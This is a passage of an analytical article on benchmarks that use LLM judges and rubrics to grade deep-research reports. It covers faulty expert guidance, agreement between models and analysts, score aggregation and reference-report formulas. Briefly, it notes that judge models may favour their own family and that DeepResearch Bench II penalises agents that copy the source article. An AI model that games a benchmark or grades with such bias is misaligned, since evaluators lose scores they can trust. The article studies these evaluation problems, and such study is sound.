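The reward appears on both sides and cancels, leaving γ times an average of the differences between V and W, which is at most γ times the largest difference. Choosing the best action on each side doesn't widen the gap. So the updated guesses are at most γ times as far apart as the old ones, even if the rewards are unbounded, as long as the updated values are finite. A report that gives the proof required by statement 2 must include these steps, which refute part of statement 4.

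The Banach theorem also requires every update to stay within the space of guesses, which here is the space of bounded functions. Bounded rewards ensure this by keeping every new guess bounded. With unbounded rewards, an update can leave the space, and the theorem no longer applies. Convergence may then fail, for example if the rewards along a path grow so fast that their discounted total is infinite.

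But convergence doesn't have to fail when rewards are unbounded. Imagine infinitely many states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where state n pays a reward of n in every step and leads back to itself. If all value estimates start at 0, the error in state n after k rounds is γ^k · n / (1 − γ). The error in each state shrinks by the factor γ every round, although no single bound covers all states. This question doesn't arise in a process with finitely many states and actions, because a finite list of rewards always has a largest one.

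Statement 4 is therefore right that unbounded rewards can cause trouble, but wrong about how. A report that correctly explains that the contraction still holds and the problem lies in the space of functions would contradict a statement with absolute priority. A strict judge would give it at most 6 on the affected items, while a report that repeated the mistake could score higher. A strong judge model might notice the error and ignore the statement, but that would violate the prompt.

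Statement 11 has a different fault, which is that it includes random seed control. A random seed is a number that makes a computer simulation repeatable. The request asks for illustrative examples and doesn't mention simulations or seeds, and an example with two states worked out by hand contains no random numbers. Seed control is surely optional here, so under Han and colleagues' own rules it shouldn't be in the guidance. The statement ends by asking only for enough detail to make the reasoning transparent, so a lenient judge could accept an example worked out by hand, but a literal-minded one could reject it for lacking seed control.

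The list also repeats itself, since statements 4, 6 and 7 all deal with whether the sign or symmetry of the rewards matters. A report that omits this point therefore falls short on three of the twelve statements. Under the prompt, the judge must mark each required element of a coverage item as met or not met and base the score on the number and type of failures. Several core gaps limit the score to 4 or less, so a judge that counts this one omission three times could score the report that low.

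The faults are modest and the list is mostly sound, and one example can't show how common such faults are in the other 49. Still, a second expert reviewed this list, and Han and colleagues chose it as their illustration.

An error in the guidance carries into the grade of every report on that task. Rerunning the judge or switching to another model won't reveal the error, because every judge reads the same guidance. Han and colleagues found that guidance made different judge models agree more with one another and with human experts, but the judges would also agree more with one another if they all followed the same mistaken guidance.

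A bad criterion in a rubric like that of ResearchRubrics is easier to find and does less harm than a faulty guidance statement in DEER. If one of 26 criteria demanded random seed control, a report that failed it would lose only that criterion's weight, and anyone reading the verdicts could see that nearly every report had failed it. DEER's judge returns only a score and a written justification for each rubric item, so a faulty guidance statement shows up only in the justifications. Such errors would be much easier to spot if the judge also returned a pass or fail for each statement.

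### Taking requirements from published articles

A benchmark can start from an article that an expert has already written, instead of asking an expert to list what a report should contain. In *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for 132 tasks in 22 fields. They used language models to help extract requirements from investigative articles by experts, and experts then spent more than 400 hours reviewing the results. The benchmark has 9,430 yes-or-no items, about 71 per task, which cover analysis, presentation and the recall of information.

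The review took about three hours per task, or two and a half minutes per item. That is enough time to check that an item is clear and matches the article, but probably not to check whether the article is right. DeepResearch Bench II can therefore include an expert's errors, as DEER can. Each error affects the score less than in DEER, because a wrong item is only one of about 71 and doesn't limit the score on the others. Items based on an article's figures can also go out of date, so an agent that finds a newer figure may fail the item.

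In January 2026, Li and colleagues found that even the strongest agents satisfied fewer than half of the items. Scores have since risen. The Chinese company Meituan reports 51.35% for its LongCat-DeepResearch, about three points more than the best of three commercial agents in the same comparison. The highest score on the leaderboard in Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* is 56.1%, but that version has 130 tasks and 9,287 items, so its scores may not be exactly comparable.

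The low scores may overstate the gap between agents and human experts, which Li and colleagues consider large. According to Mercor, an agent is not allowed to consult the article behind its task and gets credit only for discovering the same findings independently. A second expert who wrote about the same question without seeing the article would probably miss many of the items too, just as the median expert report in RubricAtlas covered only 54% of the questions for its type. A score of 56% for matching one article could therefore be quite good, and it would be easier to interpret alongside a second human author's score.

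RubricAtlas reduces the dependence on one author by combining many reports, but its items mainly show which analyses a report has completed. Wang and colleagues treat the validity of the arguments separately, and concluded that the general rules they tested for judging it needed more validation before they could count towards a combined score. The value-iteration guidance goes further, because statement 2 requires a proof and not just a mention of the contraction property. This makes the guidance more useful if it is correct, but also gives the expert more chances to make a mistake.

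### Agreement between models instead of expert authors

*FinResearchBench II* uses language models instead of experts to write its rubric items. Its 104 questions come from users of a financial research service, who asked, for instance, whether a company was a good long-term investment. Ten deep research products answered every question. The language models then read the ten reports on each question and wrote yes-or-no items about them, 14,450 in total.

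Two filters reduced this pool. First, three judge models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied each item to all ten reports on its question, and only the 3,687 items on which they agreed for every report remained. The second filter removed items that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, since these can't help to rank the products. This left 2,600 items, an average of 25 per question. The best product satisfied 58.6% of them and the worst 22.2%. The second filter widened the gap between the best and worst products from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points without changing the ranking.

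Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each labelled a sample of 4,052 cases, where a case is one item applied to one report. Their verdicts were compared with those of the three models to test whether the models could replace people as graders.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 | 3,436 |
| Models split | 245 | 371 | 616 |
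| Total | 3,112 | 940 | 4,052 |

In the 71% of cases where the models were unanimous and so were the analysts, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time, but these are likely to be the easy cases. Across the whole sample, the majority of the models agreed with the majority of the analysts in 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81.

The comparison between individuals is more informative. Mean kappa was 0.694 between a model and an analyst and 0.622 between two analysts, so by this measure, models agreed with analysts more than analysts agreed with each other. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models understand finance better. People get tired and make careless mistakes when they label thousands of cases, and a comparison between two people includes the mistakes of both.

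Raw agreement was 81.1% between analysts and 84.8% between models and analysts, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If all the disagreement came from independent random errors, the analysts would be wrong about 11% of the time and the models about 6%. But the analysts may also have disagreed for good reasons, such as different views of what counts as an adequate risk analysis. In that case, the models' judgments may have been closer to the middle of the analysts' views, rather than more accurate.

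Agreement may also be high partly because language models wrote the items, perhaps in wording that models can easily check. Agreement with a human labeller was much lower in RubricAtlas, where the items came from expert reports.

### What a consensus of models leaves out

The first filter is meant to remove vague items, and the validation suggests it partly does. The analysts were unanimous in 77% of all cases, but this rose to 83% when the models were unanimous and fell to 40% when the models were split. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that an item is unclear.

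The filter can remove items that are clear to experts. In 245 cases, the models split on an item that was clear enough for all three analysts to reach the same verdict. Some of these cases may have needed financial knowledge that one of the models lacked. They make up only 8% of the cases on which the analysts were unanimous, but the filter can remove a much larger share of items, because a split on any one of the ten reports eliminates an item. If the splits fell at random, only 44% of the items on which the analysts always agreed would survive ten reports. The splits probably cluster on certain items, so the loss should be smaller, but it could still be considerable.

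The lost items are unlikely to be a random selection. In a separate test, each judge model graded the same reports three times. A model's verdict changed at least once for 10.0% of items about insight and 6.9% of items about following instructions. A filter that requires unanimity on ten reports therefore probably favours items that need less interpretation, such as whether a report contains a particular figure, over items such as whether it draws the right conclusion from that figure.

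Content that every agent overlooks is an even bigger problem. The models wrote their items after reading the ten reports, so they were unlikely to include a requirement that none of the reports met. Of the 3,687 items that passed the first filter, 1,056 were satisfied by all ten reports and only 31 by none, and the second filter removed those 31 as well. This makes sense for ranking products, but the final rubric can't show a developer what all current agents are missing. If ten agents had written about electric buses and none had mentioned winter range, the rubric would probably omit it too, although a transport engineer would have listed it before seeing any of the reports.

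The validation is good evidence that models can apply a clear financial item about as well as an analyst can. It doesn't test whether models can choose the right items, because the analysts only decided whether reports satisfied existing ones. *FinResearchBench II* says that "gold", its name for items that survive both filters, means reproducible and informative, and does not prove that each item is correct. If all three judge models shared the misconception in statement 4 about unbounded rewards, an item based on it could pass both filters.

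*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), another financial benchmark, keeps experts involved throughout. Financial experts draft the rubric for each report-writing task, GPT-5.4 refines it, and at least three more experts review it. This is more reviewers than DEER has, so a requirement like random seed control is less likely to get past review. At least three experts also reviewed each of the 218 candidate tasks. The team kept only 40, compared with the 104 report-writing tasks in *FinResearchBench II*, even though more than 50 experts from over 40 organisations contributed.

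## From item scores to a report's grade

DEER's judge returns up to 101 scores for a report, and a program combines them into one grade. One example is the earlier report on value iteration, which plots the falling error on a few small problems but contains no proof.

### Scoring one item

The judge seems to grade one dimension at a time, because the prompt Han and colleagues print covers only request fulfilment. Each score falls into one of five bands, which have different meanings for coverage items and quality items.

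| Score | Coverage: is everything there? | Quality: how good is what is there? |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | No omissions | Top international journal |
| 7–8 | One or two minor omissions | Solid peer-reviewed journal or excellent doctoral research |
| 5–6 | Most key requirements met | Good master's thesis or standard professional report |
| 3–4 | Several key omissions | Undergraduate thesis |
| 1–2 | Most requirements missing or superficial | Below undergraduate level |

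For a coverage item, the judge sorts missing content into core gaps and minor omissions. One core gap limits the score to 6, and several limit it to 4. The example report lacks both the contraction proof and the application of the Banach theorem, both of which the guidance requires. The prompt doesn't specify whether these are one core gap or two, so a judge that counts two can give the report at most 4 for completeness, while a judge that treats the theorem as part of the missing proof can give it a 6.

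For a quality item, the judge ignores omissions and rates the academic or professional level of the existing text. It then lowers the score if a core element is weaker than the rest. Separating coverage items from quality items should show developers whether an agent omits material or handles what it includes badly.

The prompt partly undermines this separation, because the limit of 6 for reports that don't meet the guidance also applies to quality items. If the example report explains its experiments superbly, it could get an 8 for quality under the instruction to ignore omissions, but the limit may hold it to 6.

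The prompt also requires the judge to write a justification that fits the band. If the judge describes a serious deficiency but gives an 8, it must revise the score.

### Averaging the scores

The program averages in three steps:

criterion score = (mean of its coverage items + mean of its quality items) / 2

subdimension score = mean of its criterion scores

dimension score = mean of its subdimension scores

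The scoring leaves out items marked "N/A". If only coverage items or only quality items remain under a criterion, their mean becomes the criterion score. If no items remain, the criterion is left out too.

Suppose that analytical soundness had only three criteria, and that the judge gave the example report these invented scores.

| Subdimension | Criterion | Coverage items | Quality items | Criterion score |
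|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantification | Calculations are reproducible | 8, 7, 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Reasoning | Claims follow from the evidence | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Reasoning | The report answers objections | 3 | N/A | 3 |

Quantification scores 7, and reasoning scores 4, the mean of 5 and 3. The dimension score is the mean of these two scores, 5.5, whereas a plain average of the seven numbers would be 6.1. Averaging in steps prevents the three coverage items on calculations from dominating just because there are three of them.

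The "N/A" makes sense here, because the judge can't assess the quality of answers to objections if the report never gives any. But the prompt allows "N/A" wherever a report has no assessable material, so a judge that takes it literally might also mark the coverage item "N/A" instead of giving it a 3. The whole criterion would then drop out, and the dimension score would rise by half a point to 6.

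The limits for core gaps apply to single items, so averaging reduces their effect on the overall score. In the example, the coverage item that scored 4 makes up an eighth of its dimension's score. There are seven dimensions, so it makes up 1/56 of the overall score. Adding a perfect proof could raise the item from 4 to 10 and the overall score by 0.11. DEER's actual reasoning subdimension has at least five criteria, so the corresponding item normally makes up no more than 1/140 of the overall score, and the same improvement would add about 0.04.

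A missing proof should lower several items, but even this has a limited effect on the overall score. A report that got a 4 on every item for request fulfilment and analytical soundness and a 9 in the other five dimensions would score 7.6 overall. A reader who saw only that number couldn't tell that the report had failed at its main task.

The program scores the two information dimensions differently. It multiplies proportions by ten, so a report whose citations support their claims 70% of the time gets a 7 for citation support. It converts counts into points in steps of 15 supported claims, 10 supported citations or 4 supported references. Full marks require 136 claims, 91 citations and 37 references, which favours long reports.

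### The effect of equal weights

In Han and colleagues' results, the overall score is the plain average of the seven dimension scores, and recalculating it for all 16 systems confirms this. Ethics therefore counts as much as analytical soundness, and high scores for structure and style can make up for poor reasoning.

Dimensions with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking, because a dimension can only separate systems to the extent that their scores on it differ.

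| Dimension | Lowest system | Highest system | Largest possible effect on an overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request fulfilment | 4.05 | 5.57 | 0.22 |
| Analytical soundness | 4.34 | 6.18 | 0.26 |
| Structural coherence | 4.85 | 7.00 | 0.31 |
| Format and style | 6.83 | 8.15 | 0.19 |
| Ethics and compliance | 7.06 | 8.11 | 0.15 |
| Information sufficiency | 3.13 | 7.90 | 0.68 |
| Information integrity | 1.05 | 7.14 | 0.87 |

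Removing ethics from the grade leaves all 16 systems in the same order. It lowers every overall score by 0.16 to 0.42 points because ethics is an easy dimension for all of them.

The two information dimensions have far more influence, because some systems search the web and others don't. The next table shows how six of the 16 systems rank under different weights. In the middle column, request fulfilment and analytical soundness count for 25% each and the other five dimensions for 10% each. The last column leaves out the information dimensions and averages the five that the LLM judge grades.

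| System | Equal weights | More weight on request and analysis | LLM-judged dimensions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B deep research agent | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| WebThinker, a research agent | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, no search | 13 | 12 | 6 |

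When only the judged dimensions count, GPT-5.2 scores nearly the same with and without search, a difference of 0.002 points, but OpenAI's agent falls from second place to eighth and Qwen's from fifth to fifteenth. The weights matter because the dimensions rank the systems differently. Systems that search tend to do better on information and worse on the other five dimensions. If every dimension ranked the systems in the same order, no choice of positive weights could change the overall ranking.

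Which ranking is better depends on the reader's needs. Someone who will rely on a report's sources should weight information integrity heavily, while someone who already knows the literature and wants a clear argument might not. The dimension scores are public, so readers can apply their own weights, which is more useful than arguing about the official average.

### Yes-or-no items

Many benchmarks avoid the ten-point scale. The simplest alternative is to count the items a report satisfies. ResearchQA does this for 21,400 questions based on survey articles, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question averages about 7.5 items, so one verdict moves the score by around 13 percentage points. DRBench Pro also uses yes-or-no scores, but it has hundreds of items per task, so a single mistaken verdict barely changes the score.

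ResearchRubrics adds weights and penalties to this approach. The penalties count faults separately in the score. DEER's source check similarly counts unsupported claims, but other faults, such as an irrelevant digression, affect DEER's score only through the rubric items where the judge happens to notice them. Still, ResearchRubrics doesn't make its "mandatory" criteria decisive either, because a report can make up for missing one with enough optional points.

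ResearchRubrics adds a third verdict for partial credit, with the loss of agreement described earlier, while DeepResearch Bench II adds one as a penalty. Meituan's LongCat team explains in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* that an item in DeepResearch Bench II normally passes or fails, but gets −1 if the supporting sentence in the report cites the expert article behind the task. An agent that finds and copies the article therefore scores lower on that item than one that misses the answer.

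Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to check than graded scores. Anyone can search a report to check a judge's verdict that it doesn't mention depot chargers, but can't easily show that a 6 for reasoning should have been a 7.

The disadvantage of yes-or-no items is that someone has to set the threshold for a pass. The seven scores in the analytical soundness example were 8, 7, 9, 6, 4, 6 and 3. If an item needed a 7 to pass, the report would satisfy 43% of them, but if a 6 were enough, it would satisfy 71%. The graded scale records the two 6s without needing a threshold. Yes-or-no items set one implicitly, through words like "adequate", and two judges who agree closely about the quality of a passage can still give opposite verdicts.

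Yes-or-no scoring is therefore better for content that is either present or absent, such as a proof or a cost estimate. For the depth of an analysis, a graded score keeps information that a single yes-or-no verdict loses, although a rubric can recover much of it by splitting depth into several concrete requirements. DEER's coverage items would suit yes-or-no scoring well, since the judge already marks each required element as met or not met before choosing a score.

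### Scoring against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses graded scores but compares each report with another one. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. A language model writes a rubric for each task, using four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The model proposes weights for the dimensions several times and averages its proposals, then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1.

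The judge next reads the agent's report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. The weighted averages give each report a total S, and the final score is

score = 100 × S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference)).

Du and colleagues chose this method because their judge gave uniformly high scores when it read reports in isolation. A reference gives the judge something to compare each report with. Google's Gemini deep research agent, not human experts, wrote the references in or before April 2025.

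A report as good as the reference scores 50, and the scale is compressed above that. If the judge gives the reference 8 out of 10, reports with 4, 6, 8 and 10 get final scores of 33.3, 42.9, 50 and 55.6. Improving from 4 to 6 therefore adds 9.5 points, but improving from 8 to 10 adds only 5.6, and even a perfect report can't score above 55.6. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at the ranking and the proportional differences between scores, but the formula doesn't preserve proportions. The judge gives the report with an 8 twice the score of the report with a 4, but its final score is only one and a half times as high.

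### How well DeepResearch Bench's scores match expert grades

Du and colleagues validated the method on 200 reports, which four agents wrote for the 50 Chinese tasks. Three experts graded each report. They spent about an hour and a half on each set of four, or 22 minutes per report, although Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. The experts for DEER spent an hour and a half on a single report.

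The paper also tests simpler versions of the method, to show which parts of it matter.

| Version | Pairwise agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3% |
| All weights removed | 71.1% |
| Report and reference in swapped positions | 69.6% |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| No reference report | 66.6% |
| Plain prompt for a score | 58.9% |
| Experts with one another | 68.4% |

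The weights add almost nothing, and any gain from them is too small to detect with 300 pairs of reports. This fits the pattern in DEER, because the four dimensions rank the agents in mostly the same order, so changing the weights has little effect. The reference report adds almost five points, and the task-specific criteria add three. Even without a reference, the method does much better than a plain prompt.

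Du and colleagues emphasise that the judge agrees with the experts more often than the experts agree with one another. The difference is three percentage points, or about nine pairs, which could easily be chance. The comparison, as described, may also favour the judge, because it had to match the average grade of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's grade. The calculation may have been fairer than described, though. All the published figures fit 900 pairs, but one version of the method has an agreement of 70.89%, which is impossible with 300. The team may therefore have compared the judge with each expert separately, or run it three times.

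In the paper, the agents' average scores from the judge and from the experts have a Pearson correlation of 0.995. This figure is not very informative, because it is based on only four agents with large differences between them, and the plain prompt reaches 0.989 on the same test.

Within single tasks, the average Pearson correlation is 0.60 and the average Spearman correlation is 0.59. These averages exclude 13 of the 50 tasks, on which the experts disagreed about the same report more than the reports differed from one another. Excluding them is defensible, since there is no clear expert opinion to match, but the correlations therefore describe only the easier three quarters of the sample.

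### Changing the judge or the reference

Du and colleagues originally used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which cost $0.13 per report. They also tried three other models, whose pairwise agreement with the experts ranged from 68.1% for OpenAI's o3, at $0.37 per report, to 70.9% for the smaller o4-mini, at $0.04.

The benchmark had to replace its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 2026 because Google planned to withdraw the model in June. *DeepResearch Bench*, the project's GitHub page (Ayanami0730), compares three candidate replacements on the same 200 reports. GPT-5.5 had the highest pairwise agreement, at 73.0%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 71.0%. A year of progress in language models had raised agreement by less than two points. Better judges may not score much higher on this test, because disagreement among the experts limits how well any judge can predict their grades.

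Ayanami0730 announced separate leaderboards for the two judges, and GPT-5.5 now grades new entries. The four agents from the original paper ranked in the same order under the new judge.

| Agent from 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.88 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 |

All four scores rose by about one point, but the new release also handles very long reports differently, so the judge may not account for the whole increase. Reassuringly, Gemini's agent stayed in first place when another company's model did the grading.

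Meituan's LongCat team notes that the reference reports have stayed the same. By September 2026, the best system on the leaderboard had 55.99 points, so the judge scored its reports roughly 27% higher than the references. If the references get 8 out of 10, a score 27% higher already reaches the top of the scale, so old references could eventually make it hard to tell the best agents apart.

Newer references would lower every score. Suppose the benchmark adopted reports by Meituan's LongCat-DeepResearch, which scores 55.25, as its references, and the judge's underlying scores stayed the same. LongCat would drop to 50 by definition, the leader to about 51, and the Gemini agent from 2025 to about 45. The order would probably change little, because on any single task a report with a higher total gets a higher final score, whatever the reference. But a 50 would not be comparable with a 50 from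 the year before.

Reference reports can also become outdated. *DREAM* (2026) proposes a method that uses no reference reports and has a judge with access to tools write some of the criteria. In controlled tests, its scores were more sensitive to false and outdated content than those of existing benchmarks.

The scoring method also affects how large the differences between agents look. Meituan's LongCat team compares LongCat with three commercial deep research agents on three benchmarks.

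| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics suggest nearly the same relative advantage for LongCat over Gemini, although LongCat leads by 5 points on the first and 15 on the second. DeepResearch Bench's formula compresses the gap between scores. Undoing that compression shows that the judge scored LongCat's reports about 22% higher than Gemini's. On ResearchRubrics, LongCat's score is 23% higher.

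Small differences are less reliable. ChatGPT is ahead of Claude on two of the benchmarks and behind it on DeepResearch Bench II. LongCat leads ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench by only 0.30 points, and the gap between Gemini's and Perplexity's 2025 agents changed by the same amount when the benchmark switched to GPT-5.5.

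## Judging synthesis, structure, style and ethics

An LLM judge can check some qualities of a report by reading it, such as whether the conclusion answers the question in the introduction. Checking whether that answer is right requires knowledge that the report may not contain. All five dimensions that DEER's judge grades involve both kinds of checking, in very different amounts.

### Synthesis

Synthesis means combining evidence from many sources into an answer. DEER covers most of synthesis under request fulfilment and analytical soundness, and has no separate dimension with that name.

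Within request fulfilment, completeness measures whether the report covers everything the request states or implies. One item requires at least one substantial paragraph on each major requirement, and filler doesn't count. Under scope, the report must keep to its stated limits and assumptions. Helpfulness measures whether the information is specific and practical enough to act on.

A judge can find many failures of scope from the report alone. If the report on electric buses sets out to cover only the town's own routes but later counts savings from the school buses, the judge can catch this by comparing the two passages. Completeness is harder to judge because the request doesn't list everything it implies, so the judge uses the expert guidance. Helpfulness depends on the reader's situation. "Consider buying in stages" is clearly vague, but even specific advice, such as ordering twelve buses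 with a particular battery, is useless if the depot's power supply can't charge them.

Analytical soundness covers quantification and reasoning. For quantification, the calculations must be correct, the formulas must suit the problem, and another person must be able to reproduce the results. Suppose the bus report says that 20 buses, each driving 60,000 km a year and saving €0.25 per km, would save €3 million a year. A judge can redo the multiplication and get €300,000, but it can't tell from the report alone whether €0.25 is realistic.

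For reasoning, one rubric item requires the report to link every claim that needs support to the relevant facts, and another requires each major claim to follow by steps that an expert can easily trace. A judge can notice a missing step, but an argument with no missing steps can still start from a false premise. In German law exams, Nagl and colleagues found that some answers, mostly from open-weight models, followed the proper method but argued from the wrong legal rules. Their judge could recognise this because it had a reference solution. When the strongest models failed, they tended instead to write over 2,000 words but earn at most half marks for applying the law to the facts.

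### Structure and style

A judge can assess structural coherence mostly from the report's text. The introduction must present the topic, the problem and why it matters, and the body must follow the introduction's plan. The conclusion must draw the findings together without adding claims or evidence. If the bus report first mentions leasing in its conclusion, a judge can see the fault without knowing anything about leasing.

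A tidy structure isn't always useful. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the structure of a literature review is itself a claim about how the parts of a field relate. For example, a report on electric buses could have clear headings and smooth transitions but group the studies by manufacturer, which would hide the fact that range depends mainly on climate. To mark this down, the judge has to know that climate matters.

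Format and style items cover the report's layout, the quality of its sentences and paragraphs, and how easy it is to follow. They need the least outside knowledge to judge, though some depend on who will read the report. For example, a report must define technical terms that are central, ambiguous or possibly unfamiliar to its intended readers, but not terms that are standard in the field. The request about value iteration calls for a rigorous technical investigation but doesn't specify its readers, so the judge has to guess whether the report should define a contraction. An engineering student might need the definition, but a mathematician wouldn't.

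### Ethics

The ethics dimension has three parts. Sensitive handling measures whether a report uses neutral and fair language about subjects such as politics, race and gender. Safety and impact measures whether it considers the side effects and possible misuse of its proposals and avoids describing methods in a dangerous way. Balance of perspectives measures whether it includes opposing views without favouring one side.

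A judge can usually recognise insulting language without help, but it can't assess danger without knowing the subject. Instructions for mixing a cleaning product look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that two of the ingredients produce a toxic gas. Judging balance also requires knowing the subject. If nearly all specialists agree, a report that gives the few dissenters half its pages misleads the reader.

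These items fit some subjects badly. A report on value iteration contains nothing about race or politics, and a correct proof has no opposing side. The item on side effects and limitations could apply to the theorem's limits, such as its failure without discounting, but those are mathematical, and the guidance already covers them.

The judge could reasonably handle such a report in three ways. It could enter "N/A" because there is nothing to assess, give a 10 because nothing necessary is missing, or read the items literally and give a 3 because the report doesn't discuss several perspectives. If the other six dimensions average 6, a 10 for ethics makes the overall score 6.57 and a 3 makes it 5.57. If every ethics item is marked "N/A", the score stays at 6, assuming the program leaves out an empty dimension. The choice would have little effect on rankings if the judge treated all reports on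 a task alike, but the prompt doesn't ensure this.

DEER's 13 subjects include mathematics, physics and linguistics, and many of its tasks probably raise few ethical issues. High ethics scores on these tasks are weak evidence that a system would handle a sensitive subject well.

### What DEER's judge found

Han and colleagues tested 16 configurations with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Four were language models answering directly, four used extended reasoning, three added the provider's own web search, and five were deep research agents. They left out Gemini with ordinary search because its output didn't include citation information. The last column is the plain average of the five judged dimensions.

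| System | Request fulfilment | Analytical soundness | Structure | Style | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.51 | 5.02 | 6.09 | 7.49 | 7.19 | 6.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.64 | 5.33 | 6.55 | 7.85 | 7.52 | 6.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.94 | 5.48 | 6.54 | 7.99 | 7.78 | 6.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.11 | 4.75 | 5.84 | 7.21 | 7.30 | 5.84 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | | | |
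| Qwen3-235B | 5.00 | 5.33 | 6.64 | 7.88 | 7.38 | 6.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.88 | 5.81 | 6.99 | 8.09 | 7.73 | 6.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.96 | 5.48 | 6.68 | 8.10 | 7.73 | 6.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.57 | 6.18 | 7.00 | 8.06 | 8.08 | 6.98 |
| **Reasoning and search** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.05 | 4.34 | 5.68 | 6.83 | 7.06 | 5.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.52 | 5.13 | 5.99 | 7.41 | 7.37 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.57 | 6.08 | 6.97 | 8.15 | 8.11 | 6.98 |
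| **Deep research agents** | | | | | | |
| WebThinker | 4.11 | 4.64 | 5.51 | 7.35 | 7.13 | 5.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.13 | 4.69 | 4.85 | 7.06 | 7.43 | 5.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.71 | 5.37 | 6.25 | 7.59 | 7.39 | 6.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.53 | 5.22 | 5.69 | 7.22 | 7.57 | 6.05 |
| OpenAI | 4.67 | 5.29 | 6.28 | 7.66 | 7.48 | 6.28 |

Every system scored lowest on request fulfilment among the judged criteria, while ethics and style scores were high and close together. Han and colleagues conclude that these systems already write well but often reason incompletely or don't give experts what they asked for.

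This is plausible, but the scoring rules probably exaggerate the contrast. They limit the scores of reports that fall short of the guidance, and because the guidance lists required content, the limits affect request fulfilment much more than style. A system that scores 8 for style and 5 for request fulfilment isn't necessarily three points better at style.

The ethics scores also add little information beyond the scores for analytical soundness, with which they correlate at 0.91 across the 16 systems. A system that reasons well may also be better at considering side effects and opposing views, and the two dimensions overlap because analytical soundness includes the response to counterarguments. But the judge's general impression of a report may also influence every score. The results can't separate these explanations.

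### Why search might lower the scores

Reasoning models without search often scored higher on the judged dimensions than systems that searched. Qwen's average fell from 6.45 to 5.59 with search, and its deep research agent scored 5.63. Claude's fell from 6.59 to 6.08 with search and 6.05 as a deep research agent. Gemini's agent scored 0.44 below its reasoning model. GPT-5.2 was the exception, scoring almost the same with or without search.

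Han and colleagues suggest that combining varied outside information can make the problem less clearly defined and the argument less clearly structured. The scores partly support this. The three deep research agents lost most on structure compared with the reasoning models of the same name, by 0.74 points for Gemini, 0.99 for Claude and 1.79 for Qwen. But GPT-5.2's result shows that a system can search without losing quality on these dimensions.

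The choice of tasks may explain more. Much of the material for a report on value iteration is in textbooks, so a strong model can write it from memory, whereas it would need to search for this year's battery prices. The five judged dimensions also barely penalise writing from memory. The judge doesn't check facts against sources, so an invented figure can support an argument as well as a real one. The penalty appears in the separate information integrity score, where no system without search scored above 2.29.

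The search products also differ in their search systems, and perhaps in their instructions and length limits. OpenAI's deep research reports date from August 2025, before GPT-5.2 existed, so comparing them with GPT-5.2's reports also compares older and newer models. GPT-5.2 also graded its own reports, and judges can favour their own model family. This might raise its scores, but it wouldn't explain why Claude and Qwen did worse with search.

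On Zhao and colleagues' scientific literature review task, experts and an LLM judge both found that search-based systems did better on average, even on structure. The systems with and without search used different models, so search wasn't the only difference between them, but the result makes it less likely that LLM judges are simply biased against reports based on search.

### Where judges and experts agree

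DEER does not directly validate its judge's scores for individual dimensions. Its experts gave only overall grades, which can test the judge's combined score but not its scores for reasoning or ethics. If all reports get nearly the same score on a dimension, that score could be meaningless without much lowering the judge's overall agreement with the experts.

Zhao and colleagues asked experts about separate dimensions. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The experts compared two anonymous literature reviews at a time and, on each of five questions, chose the better one, a tie or "both bad". The topics came from well-cited surveys, and humans wrote some of the reviews. The researchers collected about 3,000 judgments.

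Experts preferred the human draft to the AI draft in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner on overall usefulness. Zhao and colleagues then had Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons with a minimal prompt and no detailed rubric. They converted both sets of choices into chess-style ratings, where a higher rating means more wins against strong opponents. For overall usefulness, human drafts were rated 1,669 and GPT-5.2's drafts 1,449 based on the experts' choices, but human drafts were rated 310 and GPT-5.2's 2,490 based on Qwen3-235B's.

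The next table compares the judge with the experts. The second column of figures leaves out the human drafts and compares only how the two published leaderboards rank the nine AI systems. The last two columns show how often the judge agreed with an expert, and how often two experts agreed with each other, on a single comparison.

| Dimension | Published rank correlation | AI systems only | Judge and expert | Two experts |
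|---|---|---|---|---|
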